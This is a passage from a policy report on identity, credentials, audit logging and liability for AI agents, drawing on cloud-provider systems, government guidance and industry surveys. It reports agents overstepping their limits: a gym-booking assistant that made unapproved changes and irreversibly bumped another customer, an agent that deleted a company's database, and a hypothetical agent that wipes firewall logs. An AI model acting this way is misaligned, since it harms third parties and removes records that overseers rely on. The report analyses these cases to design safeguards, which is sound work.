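| After deletion | Old permission grants remain until an administrator removes them | Automatic cleanup of related objects |

Google Cloud ties an agent's access tokens to the agent's certificate. By default, Google's services reject a token used outside the agent's runtime environment. A developer can turn this protection off so that agents can share tokens, though Google strongly discourages it.

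Google ties an agent's identity to the resource that hosts it, not to the agent's code or model. An administrator can create the identity before the agent has any code, and could presumably replace both the code and the model later without changing the identity. But deleting an agent and deploying an identical one creates a new identity with none of the old permissions. Conversations with the same deployed agent also appear to share an identity, so it is less specific than the session-level ID that Chan and colleagues proposed.

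Microsoft's agents have separate names and permissions, but agents created from the same blueprint share its credentials. According to the security company Semperis, these credentials can include client secrets, which are static keys of the kind Kasselman and colleagues advise against. Someone who stole a blueprint's secret could presumably get tokens for all its agents. Disabling a blueprint also disables every agent based on it, which would be useful if they all had the same flaw.

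Microsoft puts more emphasis on the people responsible. It says on one page that every agent identity must have at least one sponsor, but elsewhere says only that an identity "can have" one. Its software can update the sponsor automatically, for example after an employee leaves.

Even when an agent's identity is well protected, the agent may still have access to other credentials. Google's agents use their identities to get API keys and tokens for outside services from a vault. Google says an agent can never access users' raw credentials when Agent Identity is combined with its Agent Gateway and Gemini Enterprise products. Without that combination, an agent may retrieve the key itself.

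Many coding agents also don't get automatic identities. Google's system supports only agents on three of its hosting services, so it doesn't cover an agent that a developer starts from a terminal on an ordinary rented machine. AWS automatically creates identities for agents deployed through its AgentCore services, but companies that host their own agents must create identities themselves.

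## Who should issue agent credentials and answer for their misuse

The standards for agent identity specify how an agent can prove its identity, but not who should issue it. A SPIFFE certificate works the same way whether a bank or a cloud provider runs the server that issued it. The services an agent uses, such as a code host, will normally keep issuing their own access tokens, and they can always refuse a request. Someone must still decide who issues the identity that the agent presents to get those tokens.

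### Four possible issuers

The main candidates are the company the agent works for, the cloud platform that hosts it, the developer of its model, and a registry run by a government or industry body.

| Issuer | What it can verify | Whom it can cut off | Power it gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Who is responsible for the agent and whether the company still needs it | Its own agents, one at a time | Detailed records of its employees' work |
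| Cloud platform | Which software is running, and on which of its machines | Any agent it hosts | Customers who find it harder to leave, because their agents' identities would stay behind |
| Model developer | Which of its models answered a request | Any customer's agents that use its identities | Knowledge of which services its customers use, and influence over their access |
| Registry | Which legal entity operates the agent | All of an operator's agents, wherever services require registration | Influence over who may run agents at all |

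The employer is the best issuer of credentials for agents that work inside a company, because it knows when they should stop. When an employee leaves, the company knows that the employee's agents should stop, but the cloud platform still sees the same software on the same machine, and the model developer still sees ordinary requests. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends that an organization issue and track all its agents' identities through one central system. The company can pay a cloud platform to run that system, as long as the company decides which agents get an identity.

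Outsiders have less reason to trust a company that vouches for its own agent. If a website blocks the agent for bad behavior, the company can give it a new name. The website needs to know which company is responsible, and a registry could verify that. Registering companies would be more practical than registering agents, because a list of agents would have to track sub-agents that exist for ten seconds. SpruceID, a digital identity vendor, suggests adapting verifiable credentials, which are signed statements, and decentralized identifiers, which are names that no central body has to assign. The identifiers would weaken a registry's control over names, but each service would still have to decide whose statements to trust.

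A model developer might notice the same misuse across many customers, and it can already stop an agent that uses its hosted model by refusing the agent's requests, whoever issued the agent's identity. Refusing requests doesn't stop a script the agent has already started or disable a copied token. If the developer also issued the identity, suspending a customer's account could lock the customer's agents out of other companies' services, even after the customer switched to another model.

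Consumers' agents have no employer to issue their credentials. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that businesses have little control over these agents' identities and may mistake an agent for its user. FIDO, an industry body for login standards, is in the early stages of developing agent logins tied to a user's identity. Until that work matures, each service could let customers create a second, limited login for an agent.

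### Dividing the duties

Four parties can prevent misuse: the agent's maker, the operator who deploys it, the service that accepts the credential, and the user who assigns the task. One party can have several roles. For example, a developer who runs a coding agent on a personal laptop is both operator and user.

| Party | Main duties | What it can't do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Keep credentials out of the model's context by default; give each session its own name; record what the agent does | Know which of a customer's credentials are dangerous |
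| Operator | Remove credentials the task doesn't need; choose narrow permissions; name a responsible person | Create a permission that the service doesn't offer |
| Service | Offer narrow, expiring, revocable credentials; log the agent as well as the user; make deletions recoverable | Know why somebody sent a valid request |
| User | Describe the task accurately; read approval requests; report surprises | Judge every technical permission |

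Responsibility is harder to divide in an August 2026 incident described in GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026). An AI assistant made unapproved changes in an Australian gym-booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not explicitly approved and the assistant could not undo.

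If the assistant was using an ordinary customer's login, the booking system should have refused to change another customer's place, whether a person or an agent sent the request. The maker should have built an assistant that stops when a booking rule blocks it or asks the user what to do. The user is much less to blame, unless they told the assistant to get a place by any means. The customer who lost the place should be able to complain to the gym, which can restore it and then pursue the other parties.

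### When a service offers only all-powerful keys

Suppose a hosting service offers only one key, which permits every operation and never expires. The operator can't give the agent a narrower key, and the user can't approve anything less than full access. The agent's maker can hide the key from the model but can't change what the key permits. Giving each agent a separate identity doesn't help either, because the service accepts only the key.

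If the service issued a separate all-powerful key for each agent, the operator could revoke one without stopping the others, but every agent would still have full access. The operator could use a broker to refuse dangerous requests. It could also open a separate account for testing, so that a key found there can't delete production data, but it would have to set up and pay for everything twice. IMDA advises companies to ask outside suppliers of agents for scoped keys, identity tokens for each agent and logs of what each agent accesses. If a supplier can't provide them, a company should consider another product, build its own or restrict what the agent does. The same advice makes sense for any service the agent uses.

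Each customer has to pay for these workarounds, whereas the service could fix the problem once for all of them. Detailed permissions also cost the service money and can confuse customers, who may then choose the broadest option. But even a few simple options would help a great deal: an expiry date, a limit to one project or environment, and a separate permission for deletion. The last two address complaints PocketOS's founder made after the agent deleted the company's database.

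### What official bodies recommend

NIST has so far published questions and general advice on agent credentials, but no detailed guide. Its February draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposes a project to demonstrate existing identity standards on agents. The paper asks how companies should issue, update and revoke agents' keys, and how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. The first phase would cover agents inside companies but not external agents from untrusted sources, so it wouldn't help a website identify a stranger's agent.

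*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a November conference session, still calls the demonstration project "planned" and reports that NIST received more than 600 formal responses. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "Super Intelligence"), summarizes the comments and invites more. NIST's blog post recommends that agents have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates them. It also warns that an agent running under a person's local account can impersonate that person and has overly broad access.

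The most detailed official advice is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States wrote together. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced it on May 1. The agencies recommend the following for credentials:

- Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity, and the operator should deny access to any agent or key that is not in a trusted registry.
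- Credentials should expire when the job is complete, and agents should get credentials for high-impact actions only when they need them.
- Agents should give fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged request and should prove that they are running unmodified code.
- Agents should not change their own permissions, or delegate without approval unless the delegation has an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants.

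The agencies address each set of practices to developers, vendors or operators of agents, and none mainly to the outside services that accept the credentials. But an operator can't require fresh proof for each request if the service accepts only a static key. The agencies also say organizations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A company that followed this advice would not let a coding agent run on a machine with its package-publishing key.

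Singapore launched its framework on January 22, 2026, and Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports an update on May 20. IMDA recommends issuing credentials centrally and recording whether an agent acted independently or for a particular person. As a rule of thumb, people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. This would stop employees from using an agent to open payroll files they can't open themselves, but an administrator could still give an agent far too much authority.

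None of these documents is binding. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* says that complying with Singapore's framework is voluntary but that organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

European Union law is binding but applies to agent credentials only indirectly. The Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers to sell software and connected devices with secure default settings and protection against unauthorized access. Most of these duties apply from December 2027. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents affecting their products. These duties could cover a manufacturer whose agent software exposes keys, but not a customer who leaves a token in the wrong file.

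### What an audit record needs

Kotz, in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, reports that two industry coalitions want records to separate human intent from what the agent carried out. For the push to the billing repository, that would require roughly the following:

| Information | Example | Who can record it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Dana asked for a fix to the failing test and a pull request | Host process |
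| Origin of the command | The model requested it after reading the bug report | Host process |
| Actor and capacity | `coding-agent-41`, acting for `dana` | Authorization server |
| Authority | The token's identifier (never the token), its scope and expiry, and who granted it | Authorization server |
| Approval | What Dana saw and approved, and when, or that nobody had to approve | Host process |
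| Action and result | The commit pushed, and whether the code host accepted it | Code host |
| Software | Versions of the host program and the model | Host process |

A shared request number should link these entries. The entry for the command's origin best shows whether Dana or the agent acted. But they also need separate credentials, because the host process's log may miss a push by a script the agent left running.

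The agent must not be able to edit the records. In one hypothetical example from the six agencies, an employee outside the IT group asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent has the necessary permission, so it does both. The agencies recommend running agents where they can't write to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete records.

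They also recommend mutual TLS "to ensure non-repudiation", meaning that a sender can't later deny having sent a message. Mutual TLS doesn't provide this, because after the opening exchange both ends share the keys that protect the traffic. A dishonest service could invent a request, so its log doesn't prove that the agent sent it. A signature on each request is better evidence, though it shows only that someone used the agent's key.

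Booth and colleagues ask how agents can log their intent as well as their actions. The user's instruction is good evidence of what the user wanted. The model's written reasoning is weaker evidence of why the agent acted, because it may not be a faithful explanation, as IMDA notes. Investigators can use that reasoning as a lead and check it against the commands that ran.

Full transcripts may contain passwords, company secrets and a detailed picture of an employee's day. The six agencies add that agents' logs can be large and repetitive, so it seems sensible to keep the short record for a long time and the transcript only briefly. The operator's security staff need access to both during an investigation, and if anyone uses a record to blame Dana, Dana should be able to see it. The code host needs to know which agent acted and for whom, but not what Dana typed. The maker should get transcripts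 only with the operator's agreement. An outsider who is harmed should be able to learn which company is responsible, and to get more information through a court.

Companies can also use audit records to surveil employees. IMDA suggests measuring how quickly people approve agents' requests and looking for "outlier" approvers. This could reveal careless approval, but it could also lead a company to punish someone who approves quickly because most of the requests they review are routine. A company should tell employees in advance how it will use such data.

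### How many companies keep track of their agents

Most of the evidence comes from surveys that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, ran with companies that sell products in this area. The identity company Strata took part in one, which covered more than 285 IT and security professionals according to its *CSA Survey Report 2026* (2026). The Cloud Security Alliance reports that 21% of organizations had a real-time inventory of their agents, 32% had records that were not real-time, another 32% planned to build an inventory within a year, and 8% had none. Only 28% could reliably trace agents' actions to a human or system in all their environments.

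According to Strata's summary, 44% "rely on" static API keys for agents. In the Cloud Security Alliance's own wording, 44% use them or plan to, so the share already using them may be lower.

Another survey, which Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* dates to January 2026, had 228 respondents. Security Point Break's *AI Agent Overload* (2026) reports that the identity company Aembit commissioned it, and that 43% of organizations used shared service accounts for agents and 31% sometimes ran agents under a person's identity. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026), a third of respondents were unsure how often they replaced agents' credentials, and 74% agreed that agents often get more access than they need.

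The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% of organizations cannot clearly tell agents' actions from people's. This is the survey's best-known figure, but also its weakest. According to Security Point Break, these respondents could not "very clearly" tell the two apart, so the 68% may include some who could do so fairly well.

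The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) reports on a third survey, in which 82% of organizations had unknown agents running and only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents. Token Security, which sells security for agents, sponsored the survey. A company can report an unknown agent only after finding it, so the 82% are presumably organizations that had already discovered such agents.

Even a random sample of 228 responses would have a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points, and people who answer surveys about agent security may not be typical. The sponsors also benefit from alarming results. Still, respondents have no obvious reason to invent their own failure to keep an inventory. Journalists report similar findings from later surveys. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of organizations let agents act without human approval, while 49% can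 audit every action. *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a quarter of companies run agents on APIs, and that four in ten haven't worked out how those agents log in.

An inventory of agents needs more than their names. In Help Net Security's *A five-part inventory for your AI agent credentials* (2026), Roy Katmor, whose company Orchid sells identity software, recommends recording each agent's owner and purpose, tools, credentials, effective authority and actual behavior. Effective authority is easy to miss because each credential may look reasonable by itself. An agent for onboarding new employees, for example, may hold separate credentials for HR, payroll and ticketing.

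### Policy options

Secure defaults are probably the best place to start, because a maker can change them for every customer at once. Strict restrictions make agents fail more often, and users may turn off a default that interferes with their work. NIST makes a similar point about consumers, who will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy. But hiding a credential interferes much less than blocking files or commands, since a broker can still complete the request. Makers would still need exceptions for tools that don't work with brokers.

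However, "secure" needs a definition. IMDA's framework cites Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy as an example of combining secure defaults with configurable permissions. By default, CodeBuddy needs approval to edit files or run commands, but not to read files, though IMDA says that projects with access to secrets warrant stricter approval. For credentials, a better default would block the agent from reading known secret files and variables until the operator allows it.

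Procurement conditions can apply to services as well as makers. A government or large company could refuse to buy a service that doesn't offer expiring, limited credentials. Small customers don't have this bargaining power, but once a supplier builds the feature for a large customer, it can easily offer it to everyone. Suppliers may treat the conditions as paperwork, though the buyer can test the feature by requesting a read-only token and trying to delete something in a test account.

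Mandatory incident reporting would provide better evidence than surveys, but it could penalize companies with good logs, because a company that can't detect misuse has nothing to report. Surveys also define incidents differently. Token Security's survey and Zenity's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* both covered the past year, but 65% of respondents reported agent-related incidents in the first and 47% reported agent security incidents in the second. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on another category. A reporting rule could apply only to cases in which an agent used a credential beyond its purpose and affected production data or an outsider. Services should have to report too, since they may see misuse that the operator missed, and a prompt report should not by itself lead to penalties.

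Liability would give companies a financial reason to act before an incident. Holding the operator liable first to outsiders is reasonable, because the operator chose the agent and what the agent could access. The operator may object that it can't inspect the model or make a service offer narrower keys, so it would pay for other companies' mistakes. It could recover some of the cost through contracts, and IMDA advises organizations to settle each party's obligations in them. But a small company usually has to accept a large supplier's terms, so the law would also have to prevent makers and services from disclaiming duties that only they can carry out. For consumers' assistants, the maker should normally be liable first instead of the operator.

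Existing product liability law covers only some of the harm from misused agent credentials. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Only individuals can claim under it, and it excludes data used for professional purposes, so it would not compensate a company that lost its database, as PocketOS did.

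The case for mandatory identifiers is weakest at present. An agent that uses a stolen credential presents the victim's identity, so a rule requiring identifiers would not have revealed whose agents were using Hugging Face's credentials. The rule would also make honest users easier to track, and criminals would ignore it. Identifiers could still help when an honest user's agent misbehaves, as the gym assistant did. A narrow rule could require agents to identify their operator, but not their user, for payments and other consequential actions. For this to work, services would need an agreed way to check unfamiliar agents, which NIST has left out of the first phase of its project.
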